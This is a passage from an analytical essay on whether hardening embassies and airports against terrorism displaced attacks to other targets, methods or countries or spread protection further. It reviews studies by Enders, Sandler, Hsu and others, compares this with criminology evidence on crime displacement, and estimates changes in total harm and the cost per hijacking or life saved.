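There is some direct evidence that attackers moved to less protected embassies. Jenkins found that the countries with the most frequently attacked embassies had increased security, which appeared to have deterred takeovers there. In several instances, however, terrorists turned to diplomatic posts with fewer guards. In a 1990 study of four US policies, Enders and colleagues similarly found that spending on American embassies had its intended effect but put diplomats from other countries at "somewhat greater risk".

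Jenkins examined individual takeovers, while Enders and colleagues used interrupted time series, and the different methods make their results more convincing together. But "several instances" is a small number out of the 43 seizures and five attempts counted in the full report from RAND, the research institute that published Jenkins's study. The groups involved also had many different causes. A group that wants something from Iran, for example, has a reason to seize an Iranian embassy however well fortified the American one is. Iranian Arabs seized the Iranian embassy in London in 1980.

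The siege in Bogotá the same year is a more promising example. Time's *Seldom have envoys and embassies faced so many hazards—and catcalls* describes how more than a dozen guerrillas from the Colombian group M-19 seized the Dominican Republic's embassy during a reception. They captured more than 20 diplomats from 18 countries. By attacking one small embassy, M-19 took hostages whose own embassies might have been much harder to enter.

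However, attackers had used this advantage before the 1976 embassy programme, when the Palestinian group Black September carried out the Khartoum killings of 1973 at the Saudi embassy. A reception brings valuable hostages together, which would attract kidnappers even if every embassy had the same defences. Counting Bogotá as displacement would require evidence that M-19 had considered a stronger embassy and rejected it because of its security.

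### Nairobi and Dar es Salaam

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Sandler gives a combined toll of 291 dead and almost 5,000 injured. Prudence Bushnell, the ambassador in Nairobi, told the 2005 hearing that the bomb there exploded in the parking lot and killed or injured half the people in the embassy.

Both embassies were weak targets. The inquiry led by Admiral William Crowe found that neither had the 100 feet of open ground between the building and the street that the department's standards required. Bushnell quoted the inquiry's criticism of the "collective failure" of successive governments to provide enough money for security. The bombings therefore fit the theory that when some embassies are fortified, attackers turn to those that are not.

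But most American embassies were poorly protected at the time, so al-Qaeda's choice of two such embassies reveals little. If there were about 200 missions, as there were in 2005, and each of the 49 facilities built or upgraded by September 1998 was a separate mission, roughly 150 remained below the new standards. Two missions chosen at random would both have been below standard 57 per cent of the time. Al-Qaeda also needed people who could watch the buildings, assemble the bombs and drive them there, which would have limited its choice regardless of embassy security.

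The case is stronger evidence that partial hardening leaves serious gaps than that it diverts attacks. To show diversion, a researcher would need to know which embassies al-Qaeda would have attacked if all had been equally weak. The researcher cannot infer this from the location of the bombings, but might learn it from interviews, captured plans or trial evidence.

### Whether diplomats became safer after 1998

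A 2024 study of 555 terrorist attacks on American diplomats from 1970 to 2019 treats 1998 as the turning point. It compares attempted and completed attacks in the Global Terrorism Database with changes in diplomatic security. From 1970 to 1998, terrorists attacked diplomats because they saw them as soft but symbolic targets, and they exploited slow and flawed security reforms. After the 1998 embassy bombings, according to the study, security improved so much that diplomats were no longer a viable target.

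Attacks on American diplomats had already fallen in the 1990s. The study attributes that decline largely to the worldwide fall in terrorism after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it does not credit embassy security with the whole improvement. This is sensible, but the effect of security is hard to isolate when attacks on diplomats also follow general trends in terrorism. Comparing attacks on American diplomats after 1998 with those on American businesses or other countries' diplomats would give a better idea of what the new measures achieved.

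The timing is also uncertain. Greg Starr, a senior State Department security official, told the House Committee on Government Reform that the department had improved its buildings in 1999-2001 but could not remove critical weaknesses, such as short distances from the street and poor blast resistance. It then began a long-term programme to replace 180 of its most vulnerable facilities. If attacks fell immediately after 1998, these new buildings cannot be the reason, although extra guards and teams looking for hostile surveillance might be.

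The claim that diplomats were no longer a viable target is too strong. Terrorists shot Laurence Foley, who worked for the US development agency, outside his home in Amman in 2002, and militants killed the American ambassador to Libya in Benghazi in 2012. The study's view of the earlier period is also hard to reconcile with Enders and Sandler's. If security before 1998 was as poor as the study suggests, it probably did not cause both a large fall in attacks on embassies and a large rise in assassinations.

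### From diplomats to other citizens

A shift in attacks from diplomats to other Americans is the hardest to detect, because Americans abroad are so numerous and varied. As a rough check, State Department totals reprinted by Sandler show that attacks on all US interests rose from an average of 152 a year in 1973-1976 to 175 in 1977-1980. But transnational attacks worldwide rose by a similar proportion, so the share aimed at US interests barely changed, going from 38 to 37 per cent.

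If fortification had prevented 20 attacks a year on diplomatic targets and nothing had replaced them, the American share should have fallen to about 36 per cent. The share varied between 34 and 44 per cent from year to year, so the difference between 36 and 37 per cent is far too small to show whether other attacks replaced all of those prevented or none of them.

By 2005 officials were nevertheless planning for such a shift. Christopher Shays, who chaired the hearing, said that people living and working outside fortified compounds would draw terrorists looking for "the next tier of targets". Ford cited recent attacks on housing compounds in Saudi Arabia, places of worship in Turkey and a school in Beslan, Russia. They showed that terrorists would strike such places, but not that stronger American embassies had diverted them there. Beslan is an especially poor example because the attackers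 were not looking for an alternative to an American embassy.

### Protecting staff outside the walls

By the time of the hearing, the State Department had taken many steps to protect its staff outside embassies. Starr said it had delivered more than 1,500 armoured vehicles in seven years and was spending over $100 million a year on guards, patrols and response teams for staff homes. It also provided alarms, radios and shatter-resistant window film to some schools, and moved families and non-essential staff out of dangerous posts. Over the previous 16 years, a post had begun such a departure every three and a half weeks on average.

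GAO still found large gaps. The department had no overall strategy for protecting soft targets, and its security for homes was designed mainly to deter crime. Three investigations of attacks on officials had concluded that practical training in skills such as spotting surveillance and evasive driving could have saved their lives. The department had not made its practical counterterrorism course compulsory, and none of the five posts GAO visited was following the personal security checks introduced in 2003. Starr agreed that the department had to move from briefing its staff to training them.

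Most attackers kept out of fortified embassies do not seem to have turned to attacking diplomats on the road or at home. GAO counted only 32 such attacks in about 37 years, although diplomats were apparently easier to attack there than inside a fortified embassy. Some attackers may have been unable to find out where diplomats lived or when they travelled. Others may have wanted the publicity of attacking an embassy, which killing a little-known official would not bring.

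## Whether attacks move to other countries or fall there too

Strong defences in one country may push attackers into another. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and other rich countries tightened their borders and protected more of their airports and public buildings, but their citizens abroad remained easier to reach. Attacks on American targets became more common in the Middle East and Asia over the next two years. But worldwide they later fell below their earlier level, and the early rise was probably too large for American defences to explain much of it.

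### Rich and poor countries

In *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, Enders and Sandler (2005) looked for such a shift in about 12,500 transnational attacks that ITERATE recorded for 1968-2003. They grouped the attacks by the World Bank income class of the country where each began. In 2000, low-income countries had incomes of at most $755 per person, and high-income countries had more than $9,265.

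Their interrupted time series accounts for the rise of fundamentalist terrorism, which they date to late 1979, and the end of the Cold War in late 1991. Two other variables distinguish a temporary shock in the third quarter of 2001 from a permanent change starting then.

The table shows their average number of attacks per quarter in the nine quarters before and the nine after the quarter containing 11 September.

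| Where the attack began | All, before | All, after | US target, before | US target, after | US target with casualties, before | US target with casualties, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 33.1 | 26.3 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| Middle-income countries | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| High-income countries | 5.6 | 12.9 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| World | 42.3 | 46.6 | 16.7 | 24.1 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
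| Western Hemisphere | 12.3 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Europe | 6.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Eurasia | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Africa | 9.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Middle East | 4.8 | 15.0 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Asia | 7.8 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Total attacks fell in low-income countries and more than doubled in high-income ones, the opposite of what would be expected if attacks had moved from rich to poor countries. In the regressions, Enders and Sandler found no lasting change in high-income countries and a fall of 12.5 attacks a quarter in low-income ones, which narrowly missed the 5 per cent significance level. They again found no general shift when they counted only the 31 richest countries as high-income.

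They found an exception in attacks on American targets that caused casualties, which rose by an estimated 4.6 a quarter worldwide, 3.5 of them in low-income countries. But low-income countries already had 73 per cent of such attacks before September 2001 and had 71 per cent afterwards, so the increase is weak evidence of a shift from rich countries to poor ones.

### The Middle East and Asia

Enders and Sandler found more convincing signs of a shift between regions. Attacks on American targets rose significantly in the Middle East, and those with casualties rose significantly in both the Middle East and Asia. They suggest that terrorists responded to American homeland security by attacking Americans closer to the terrorists' bases, where they had supporters and did not need to cross guarded borders.

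The main difficulty is that there were few attacks on American soil to displace. Before September 2001, all high-income countries together had 1.8 attacks a quarter on American targets, so the United States had at most that many. The Middle East and Asia gained almost 12 a quarter. Even if every attack in the United States had moved there, that would explain less than a sixth of the increase. The Western Hemisphere lost about six attacks a quarter, but most of its earlier attacks must have been in Latin America, where American border security offered little protection.

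Al-Qaeda might have attempted many more attacks in the United States after 2001 if the country had not strengthened its defences, but nobody can count those attacks. The American invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 also affected terrorism, by creating new grievances and bringing more Americans within terrorists' reach. ITERATE excludes roadside bombs against the occupying forces in Iraq but includes kidnappings of foreign workers there. Enders and Sandler had no usable series for homeland security spending, so their variable for a permanent change combines the effects of the wars and the new defences. Africa also fits their explanation poorly, because attacks there fell by three-quarters although many African countries could not afford extensive protection.

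Later papers describe the shift more confidently. Enders, Hoover and Sandler (2014), in *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism*, write that transnational attacks moved to poorer countries as homeland security improved after 2001. Yet in their analysis of 1970-2010, a shift towards lower-income countries began in the early 1990s, years before the new security measures. At that time, left-wing groups that had attacked rich countries were declining, and religious fundamentalist and separatist groups were gaining influence.

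Gaibulloev and Sandler also infer displacement from changes in regional shares. The Middle East and North Africa had 17 per cent of transnational attacks in 1968-2001 and 35 per cent in 2002-2016. But the world total fell from 358 a year to 165, so the region's yearly number barely changed, from about 61 to 58. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa together had about 32 more attacks a year, while Europe, Central Asia, the Americas, East Asia and the Pacific had about 220 fewer. Even if displacement caused the whole increase, it replaced only about one in seven of the attacks that stopped elsewhere.

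### Attacks on Americans abroad after 2003

Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, directly tested whether attacks were displaced from the United States. They estimated a vector autoregression for 1994-2013 with two series, attacks inside the United States and attacks on American targets abroad. They found significant falls in both, whereas displacement would have reduced attacks at home and increased them abroad.

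They argue that most groups hostile to the United States are fighting local conflicts and mainly attack local targets. Only a handful have ever operated in other countries. Better American defences therefore hardly affected most groups, which had no lost attacks to replace. This is a good reason to expect little displacement, but it does not explain why attacks on Americans abroad fell, so something else must have reduced these groups' attacks.

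The choice of years explains much of the disagreement with Enders and Sandler, whose data end in 2003. Their figure of 24.1 attacks a quarter on American targets is higher than the averages for both the previous nine quarters (16.7) and 1992-2001 (16.2). But Gaibulloev and Sandler's totals imply an average of about 11 a quarter for 2002-2016, and the first two of those years were so violent that the average after 2003 must have been nine or ten. Gaibulloev and Sandler's definition of American interests seems somewhat narrower, but correcting for this would raise the figure only to about 12 or 13, still below the level of the 1990s. Attacks on Americans abroad thus rose for about two years and then fell, and a study that continues to 2013 includes far more of the fall.

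The choice of baseline matters more for attacks on all countries' interests. These attacks averaged 46.6 a quarter after September 2001, which is 10 per cent above the average for the preceding nine quarters, when attacks were relatively few, but 30 per cent below the average for 1992-2001.

Attacks on American targets abroad also became deadlier after September 2001. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, found that the share that killed someone rose from 23 per cent to about 64 per cent. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, it rose by 18 percentage points. The share for other countries' targets did not change significantly, so a worldwide trend towards deadlier terrorism is an unlikely explanation.

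They attribute the change to a backlash against American counterterrorism, but the share can also rise because minor attacks stop. If attacks fell from 100 to 36 and 23 were fatal in both periods, the fatal share would rise from 23 to 64 per cent. This cannot fully explain the first two years, when the number of attacks with casualties more than tripled in Enders and Sandler's data.

A study of a longer period supports the finding that attacks did not simply move abroad. Güler and Demir (2024), in *How Effective Are the Post-9/11 U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*, applied interrupted time series analysis to monthly data for 1981-2020. Attacks inside the United States dropped in the first month after September 2001, with no significant upward trend afterwards. Abroad, successful attacks on American targets and the number of victims began to trend downwards. The drop at home came before most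 of the new security was in place, so it may reflect greater alertness or an unusually quiet month rather than the policies that followed.

The fall abroad may not be a diffusion of benefits, because the United States was also attacking al-Qaeda, cutting off its money and rebuilding embassies, all of which could protect Americans abroad directly. A fall in the attacks these measures were meant to stop is evidence that they worked. To show diffusion, a study would have to separate the effect of defences inside the United States from the effect of government action overseas. War on the Rocks' *Terrorism Before and During the War on Terror* suggests that counterterrorism may have reduced attacks outside conflict zones, but that the data are insufficient to establish this.

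### How protection could spread

Diffusion can occur when attackers overestimate how far a measure reaches. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, describes two such errors. Offenders may not know where the extra risk ends, or they may exaggerate the extra effort and decide the crime is no longer worthwhile. A group that sees new guards at one embassy might assume that the embassy in the next country has them too. The benefit should fade as attackers test the defences and find the gaps.

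A failed attack can also expose the people behind it. Suppose a group attempts ten hijackings, and better searches raise the number that fail from two to five. If the arrests after each failure prevent two later attacks of other kinds, the three extra failures prevent six. But this works only if the group still attempts hijackings, which is more likely when the defence is hidden.

Finally, preventing an attack also prevents any imitations it would have inspired. Holden's estimates of how often successful hijackings led to further attempts suggest that this effect can be large. Imitation can cross borders because people in many countries follow the same news. This may partly explain the modest link that Landes found between foreign and US hijackings. Imitation mainly explains why attacks of the same kind fall elsewhere, and gives less reason to expect kidnappings to fall when hijackings stop.

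Diffusion and displacement can happen together. Hsu and Apel found signs of both after airports installed metal detectors. When the total number of attacks hardly changes, the two effects may be offsetting each other.

### How often ordinary crime moves

Criminologists have much more evidence on these effects, mostly from measures against burglary, theft and other common crimes. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Many evaluations tested for several effects, for a total of 572 tests. The police guide breaks them down as follows.

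| Possible change | Tests | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The guide concludes that displacement is the exception and that diffusion is at least as likely. That is true of all the tests combined, but only because of the results for place. In the 300 tests that did not concern place, displacement appeared in 28 per cent and diffusion in 17 per cent. Displacement was more common than diffusion in each of the two categories closest to a switch between attack modes, kind of crime and method.

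These percentages are shares of tests, so 26 per cent does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes reappeared. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the figures are only a general guide. Guerette and Bowers compared the amount of displacement with the original reduction in 13 studies that allowed it. When crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction.

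Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. In 1993 Eck found little or no displacement in 30 of 33 studies. A year later Hesseling found no displacement in 40 per cent of 55 studies, so most found at least some, and six reported diffusion. A more recent evaluation of a British neighbourhood renewal programme found diffusion in 23 per cent of 383 surrounding zones, displacement in 2 per cent and no sign of either in the rest.

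Most of this evidence concerns short distances. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed studies of whether policing in one area affected crime nearby. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review by Telep and colleagues, partly filled the gap in evidence on larger areas by gathering 43 studies of areas larger than crime hot spots. But moving to another district is much easier than moving a terrorist campaign to another country.

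Barnes's *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* explains why studies may miss displacement. Many evaluations cover too few crimes, look for only one or two kinds of change, or do not test whether an increase could be due to chance. Evaluations of successful programmes are also more likely to be published. Suppose a measure prevents 20 burglaries, but the burglars commit 20 elsewhere, spread evenly over five districts that normally have 100 each. Each district's total rises by only four, well within its normal variation of about ten. Displacement is complete, but a researcher who examines the districts one by one would probably miss it.

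Barnes also points out that the answer depends on how displacement is defined. If alarms make bank burglary so difficult that a new generation of criminals never learns it and robs shops instead, some researchers would call this displacement, but others would not, because those criminals had never tried to burgle a bank. The same problem arises with terrorism when a new group starts with kidnappings because older groups have found hijacking too hard.

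### Whether terrorists behave like burglars

Many ordinary offenders are opportunists. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. The police guide expects more displacement among career criminals and other strongly motivated offenders, because they are readier to learn new skills and find new targets. Members of a terrorist group who have given up jobs and accepted the risk of prison or death seem closer to the strongly motivated offenders. They can also pool money and knowledge, and they usually have many targets to choose from that would serve their cause.

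However, offenders of all kinds tend to stay with places and methods they know. The guide calls this "familiarity decay", meaning that displacement becomes less likely with distance from the original crime. This should apply strongly to terrorism abroad, where attackers need documents, hiding places and people they trust. Consistent with this, Hsu and colleagues observe that few anti-American groups operate outside their own countries. Groups with international networks, such as al-Qaeda, are exceptions, and they worry governments most.

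The crime reviews are therefore evidence against the assumption that every prevented attack reappears elsewhere. They do not show how often organised groups switch, because their averages combine determined offenders with many people who barely planned their crimes. The findings may apply better to lone attackers with few skills than to trained groups, though a political motive can make even a lone attacker persistent.

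### Animal rights and environmental extremists

In *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits into Evaluations of Counterterrorism*, a University of Maryland study, Safer-Lichtenstein (2015) tested for both effects among political offenders, using a database of incidents involving the animal rights and environmental movements. Safer-Lichtenstein first tested whether government action against terrorism in these movements deterred it, then looked at non-terrorist actions, both by groups that had used terrorism and by groups that had not.

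If terrorists had turned to lesser offences, those offences should have increased as the government acted. The published version of *An Explicit Consideration of Unintended Consequences from Counterterrorism Policy* (Safer-Lichtenstein, 2017) reports no evidence of displacement. Several government actions were instead followed by declines in offences they had not targeted. A decline among groups that had never used terrorism would be especially interesting, since losing a terrorist method could not have affected them directly. Such groups may have feared that the authorities would treat them as terrorists too.

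The result is weaker evidence about hardening, however. New laws and prosecutions can threaten a whole movement, so their effect is closer to cutting its resources or making every kind of attack harder than to installing metal detectors at one kind of target. The basic theory predicts little switching in that case. The study also examined movement from terrorism to less serious acts, whereas the worry about protecting airports and embassies is that attackers will switch to something equally serious or worse.

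These movements may be unusual as well. *A Comprehensive Application of Rational Choice Theory* (Carson, Dugan and Yang, 2019) describes the radical environmental movement as a "uniquely rational" perpetrator. Such activists might quickly give up when attacks become harder or riskier, or switch just as quickly to an easier or safer alternative if one existed. A closer parallel to airport or embassy security would be a study of whether they turned to other targets after a single type, such as animal laboratories, became harder to attack.

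## Whether total harm fell

Counting attacks cannot show whether a countermeasure made people safer, because a hijacking in which everyone walks off the aircraft in Havana counts the same as a bomb that kills everyone on board. Total harm is the number of attacks of each kind multiplied by their average harm, added up over all kinds. Harm can include deaths, injuries, captivity, damage and lost income, so the total depends partly on how these are weighted.

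Airport searches and fortified embassies probably made little difference to the number of people terrorists killed in an ordinary year, because the kinds of attack they prevented usually killed few people or none. Their value depends more on whether they changed the risk of a very large attack, which is hard to judge even from decades of counts.

### The break-even rule

Suppose hardening prevents N attacks, each of which would have done harm H₁. Attackers replace them with xN attacks of other kinds, each doing harm H₂, where x is the displacement ratio. The change in total harm is

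x·N·H₂ − N·H₁ = N·H₁·(x·H₂/H₁ − 1)

Total harm therefore falls if the displacement ratio multiplied by the relative harm of the substitute attack, H₂/H₁, is below one. For example, if one kidnapping replaces every four hijackings, total harm falls if a kidnapping does less than four times as much harm as a hijacking.

The rule assumes that the attacks that still get through are no worse than before. If n hijackings still happen and each now does extra harm, n times that extra harm must be counted as a gain for the attackers.

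In the Campbell review, as summarised by CrimeSolutions, airport security was associated with an average of 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more incidents of other kinds. That would give a displacement ratio of 1.09, so total harm fell only if the other incidents were on average at least 8 per cent less harmful than hijackings. If they were half as harmful, the measures removed 46 per cent of the harm that the prevented hijackings would have done. If they were three times as harmful, the measures added more than twice the harm they prevented.

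This is only an illustration, because 6.8 is not a count of extra attacks. Some of the findings behind it measured deaths, which are already a form of harm, so it makes no sense to multiply them by harm per attack. The review found no significant change in hijackings and other incidents combined, but the example shows that this leaves the question of harm open, because the same number of attacks can cause much more or much less harm.

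### When a worse-off attacker does more damage

In the earlier example of a group with a fixed budget and an elasticity of substitution of 2, doubling the price of a hijacking led to 3.3 fewer hijackings and 1.7 more kidnappings. The displacement ratio is 0.5, so total harm rises if a kidnapping does more than twice as much harm as a hijacking. With perfect substitutes, the group replaces each of its five hijackings with a kidnapping, and total harm rises if a kidnapping is even slightly more harmful. With an elasticity of 1 or less, kidnappings do not increase, so total harm falls no matter how harmful a kidnapping is.

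The group is worse off unless hijackings and kidnappings are perfect substitutes, in which case it is as well off as before. When the elasticity is 2, the value it places on its attacks, V, falls by a quarter, from 5 to 3.75. If a hijacking does 1 unit of harm and a kidnapping does 3, the metal detectors raise total harm to the public by 8 per cent, from 20 to 21.7.

This can happen only because the group and the public value the attacks differently. The group values a hijacking and a kidnapping equally, perhaps because both bring the same publicity, but the kidnapping does the public three times as much harm. A group that wanted to do as much harm as possible would already have been using its budget in the most harmful way it could find. Making one type of attack more expensive would remove some of its options without adding any, so harm could fall or stay the same but not rise. Hardening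 is therefore most likely to increase harm when attackers had been holding back from the deadlier methods available to them.

The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine may have been such a group. *Airport attacks* (Duchesneau and Langlois, 2017) describes how it mostly avoided killing civilians in its early operations and used hijackings to demand the release of prisoners. On 8 May 1972 its members flew a hijacked Sabena airliner to Lod Airport near Tel Aviv, where Israeli commandos stormed the aircraft and one passenger died. Three weeks later, three members of the Japanese Red Army, acting for the Popular Front, took guns and grenades out of their hand luggage in the same airport and killed 28 people. The second attack was a reprisal for the raid, so it is not a clear example of substitution. But the raid had also shown that hijacking would no longer win concessions from Israel,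 and the attack that followed killed far more people than the hijacking had.

### How deadly the alternatives were

The table uses totals from Duchesneau and Langlois, who classified 635 terrorist attacks on civil aviation between 1931 and 2016. The last column applies the break-even rule, with deaths as the only harm, to a terrorist who switches from hijacking to another method.

| Attack mode | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack | Displacement ratio at which deaths rise |
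|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 221 | 279 | 1.3 | – |
| Attack on an airport | 232 | 468 | 2.0 | above 0.63 |
| Attack on an aircraft from the ground | 106 | 1,182 | 11 | above 0.11 |
| Sabotage, such as a bomb on board | 56 | 1,726 | 31 | above 0.04 |
| Suicide mission | 20 | 3,159 | 158 | above 0.01 |

On average, one act of sabotage killed as many people as 24 hijackings. The 1973 measures probably prevented no more than five or six terrorist hijackings a year, which together would have killed about seven people. If the measures also led terrorists to bomb one more aircraft every four or five years, they did not reduce deaths from terrorism overall. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an increase that small would be almost impossible to detect in the data.

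Most of the hijackings prevented were not the work of terrorists, and these were even less deadly than terrorist hijackings. Duchesneau and Langlois list 1,087 hijackings that they could not definitely classify as terrorist, with 535 deaths, or about one for every two hijackings. Preventing each one saved few lives on average, but substitution offset little of that gain, because these hijackers were unlikely to turn to bombing.

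The comparison looks much better for measures that keep bombs off aircraft, because terrorists would have to carry out 15 attacks on airports for every bombing prevented before deaths rose. Duchesneau and Langlois argue that hardening aircraft has transferred a good deal of risk to airports, where crowds queue in places that anyone can enter, but their own counts only weakly support this. Terrorists have attacked airports between zero and ten times in almost every year since 1970, with no upward trend, while other attacks on aviation have become rare since 2001. Displacement should have increased attacks on airports, unless they would otherwise have declined too. But in 2016 terrorists killed 60 people at airports in Brussels and Istanbul, the highest yearly total in the data.

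The same rule applies to embassies. Enders and Sandler argue that governments should try to steer terrorists towards less harmful kinds of attack, and that embassy security did the opposite, because the attacks it prevented had usually injured nobody. GAO counted 32 attacks on officials outside embassies, with 23 killings. Even if all 32 were substitutes for attacks on fortified buildings, they would have added about 0.47 deaths a quarter, while attacks on US diplomatic targets fell by almost five a quarter. In that case, total deaths would have risen if the prevented attacks would have killed, on average, fewer than one person per ten attacks.

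That is quite possible for attacks that mostly consisted of threats, small bombs and broken windows. But not all 32 attacks could have been substitutes, so the real break-even point is lower. The calculation also leaves out the rare embassy bombing that kills hundreds.

### Whether attacks became more severe

In a study published in 2000, Enders and Sandler found that transnational terrorism had declined after the Cold War but that each incident was almost 17 percentage points more likely to kill or injure someone. NSF's *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies* reports Sandler's view that this increase was partly due to the growth of religious and amateur terrorism and partly due to governments' defences. By attacking people instead of buildings, terrorists may have killed or injured more people in fewer attacks.

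Hardening can explain only part of the increase. If terrorists had replaced five harmless attacks on American diplomatic targets each quarter with five assassinations, the share of incidents with casualties would have risen by about five percentage points at mid-1970s levels of terrorism, or seven at the lower levels of the 1990s. The count of 32 attacks on officials implies that the true effect was much smaller. The timing also fits poorly. Airports and embassies already had their new defences for most of the Cold War years in the comparison, so any effect on severity should have appeared long before 1991.

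The rise of religious terrorist groups fits the timing better. Enders and Sandler cite counts in which religious groups made up 11 of the 48 active terrorist groups in 1992 and 25 of 58 in 1995. Groups that want to frighten a government into negotiating have some reason to limit the killing, but a group that sees its victims as enemies of God may not.

As with attacks on Americans abroad after 2001, the share of incidents causing casualties could also have risen because harmless attacks stopped. If 30 of every 100 incidents caused casualties, losing 36 harmless ones would raise the share by 17 points. Hardening may have stopped some of those attacks, in which case the higher share would be a sign of success.

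The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) reports that attacks on aviation and on US diplomatic targets did not become deadlier after those targets were hardened. Hsu and McDowall examined attacks between 1970 and 2001 to see whether terrorists had used more force to overcome the new defences. They counted attacks with at least one confirmed casualty other than a terrorist. The result suggests that the simple break-even rule, which ignores any change in the attacks that still get through, is a reasonable approximation for these two cases.

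The test covers only the protected targets, so it cannot show whether attackers who switched to other targets killed more people there. It also counts attacks rather than victims, so an attack that wounds one person counts the same as one that kills 200.

Other evidence suggests that terrorists do use more destructive methods against strong defences. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which uses data on attacks in more than 150 countries from 1970 to 2016, found that militants launched suicide attacks more often against hard targets, and succeeded with them more often there. But the study compares different targets, not the same targets before and after hardening. Many of the hard targets were military, and militants may have been willing to lose more of their own members to attack soldiers, regardless of how well the soldiers were protected.

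After September 2001, transnational terrorist attacks fell but deaths from them rose. Sandler, Arce and Enders (2008), in *The Challenge of Terrorism*, compared 2002-2006 with 1990-2001. There were 129 fewer incidents a year, a fall of 34 per cent, and 120 fewer injuries, but 67 more deaths. Total human harm therefore rose if one death is as bad as more than 1.8 injuries, which most people would probably accept. Sandler and colleagues suggest that terrorists made fewer attacks but tried to achieve more with each, and that only the more determined groups carried on. The later period also includes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of security measures.

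### What it cost to prevent a hijacking

A measure that reduces total harm may still be a poor use of money. Landes estimated that US airlines and airports spent $71.56 million on compulsory screening in 1974. He applied that annual figure to the period from January 1973 to September 1976, added the government's spending on equipment and subtracted what it saved by employing fewer air marshals and other guards. The net cost was $194 million in 1974 dollars, or about 26 cents per passenger.

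If the searches accounted for all 41 to 60 hijackings prevented, they cost $3.24 million to $4.74 million for each prevented hijacking. If the agreement with Cuba accounted for all of the increased risk of capture during or after a hijacking, the cost of the searches rises to between $4.74 million and $9.25 million per prevented hijacking. Landes calculated that screening was worth its cost if being hijacked was as bad for the average passenger as losing $76,718 to $219,221, though he did not try to estimate the value of preventing a hijacking. That loss would be high for an unplanned night in Havana, but not for a serious risk of death.

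His estimates leave out the passengers' time. In an article on later security measures, the Cato Institute cites official values of $42 to $48 an hour in 1995 dollars and concludes that arriving half an hour earlier cost American travellers about $9 billion a year. At $42 an hour, a minute is worth 70 cents, or roughly 23 cents in 1974 prices, so a delay of just over a minute per passenger would have doubled the cost of the 1973 searches.

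Substitution raises the cost further. The adjusted cost is the cost per hijacking prevented divided by one minus the product in the break-even rule, so it grows without limit as the product approaches one. If substitute attacks did half as much harm as the prevented hijackings would have done, the cost of removing one hijacking's worth of harm would double, to between $6.5 million and $18.5 million.

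Stewart and Mueller made similar calculations for the security measures in use since 2001 in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*. They assumed that without new security there would be one attack like that of 11 September every ten years, killing 300 people a year on average. They credited stronger cockpit doors with a sixth of the reduction in this risk, or 50 lives a year. Since the doors cost $40 million a year, each life saved cost $800,000. Air marshals cost $900 million a year and travelled on perhaps a tenth of the relevant flights, so they saved about five lives a year at $180 million each. US regulators usually accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

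The shares of a sixth and a tenth are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast between the two measures depends little on them. The doors would still cost less than $10 million per life saved if they reduced the risk by only 1.33 per cent. Marshals would still cost $30 million per life saved even if they were certain to stop any hijacking on their flights and nothing else worked.

Later work calculates how often attacks would have to occur for a measure to pay for itself, rather than guessing how often they would occur. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, found that a second barrier in front of the cockpit is worthwhile if there would otherwise be one successful attack every 200 years. The threshold is one every 50 years for arming pilots and more than two a year for air marshals.

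Passenger searches, the modern successor to the measures of 1973, also do badly on these calculations. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, estimated that 93 per cent of attempts by a terrorist organisation to bring down an airliner with a passenger-carried bomb would fail. If the checkpoints caught nobody, about 90 per cent would still fail, because of police work, faulty bombs, alert passengers and aircraft that survive explosions. Multiplying the difference of about three percentage points by a 15 per cent yearly chance of an attempt and a loss of $25 billion gives a benefit of 15 cents for each dollar spent on checkpoints. Air marshals return two cents per dollar and police investigations 69 cents.

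This does not justify closing the checkpoints. The 15 per cent is the chance of an attempt by someone the existing defences failed to deter, and it would surely be higher if passengers could carry anything on board. Stewart and Mueller attribute half of each measure's cost to deterrence and compare only the other half with the attempts it stops. They also had little data on how often each measure works, so they converted phrases such as "probably not" into probabilities. They put the chance that a checkpoint stops a bomber at 30 per cent, while others have estimated 50 to 85 per cent.

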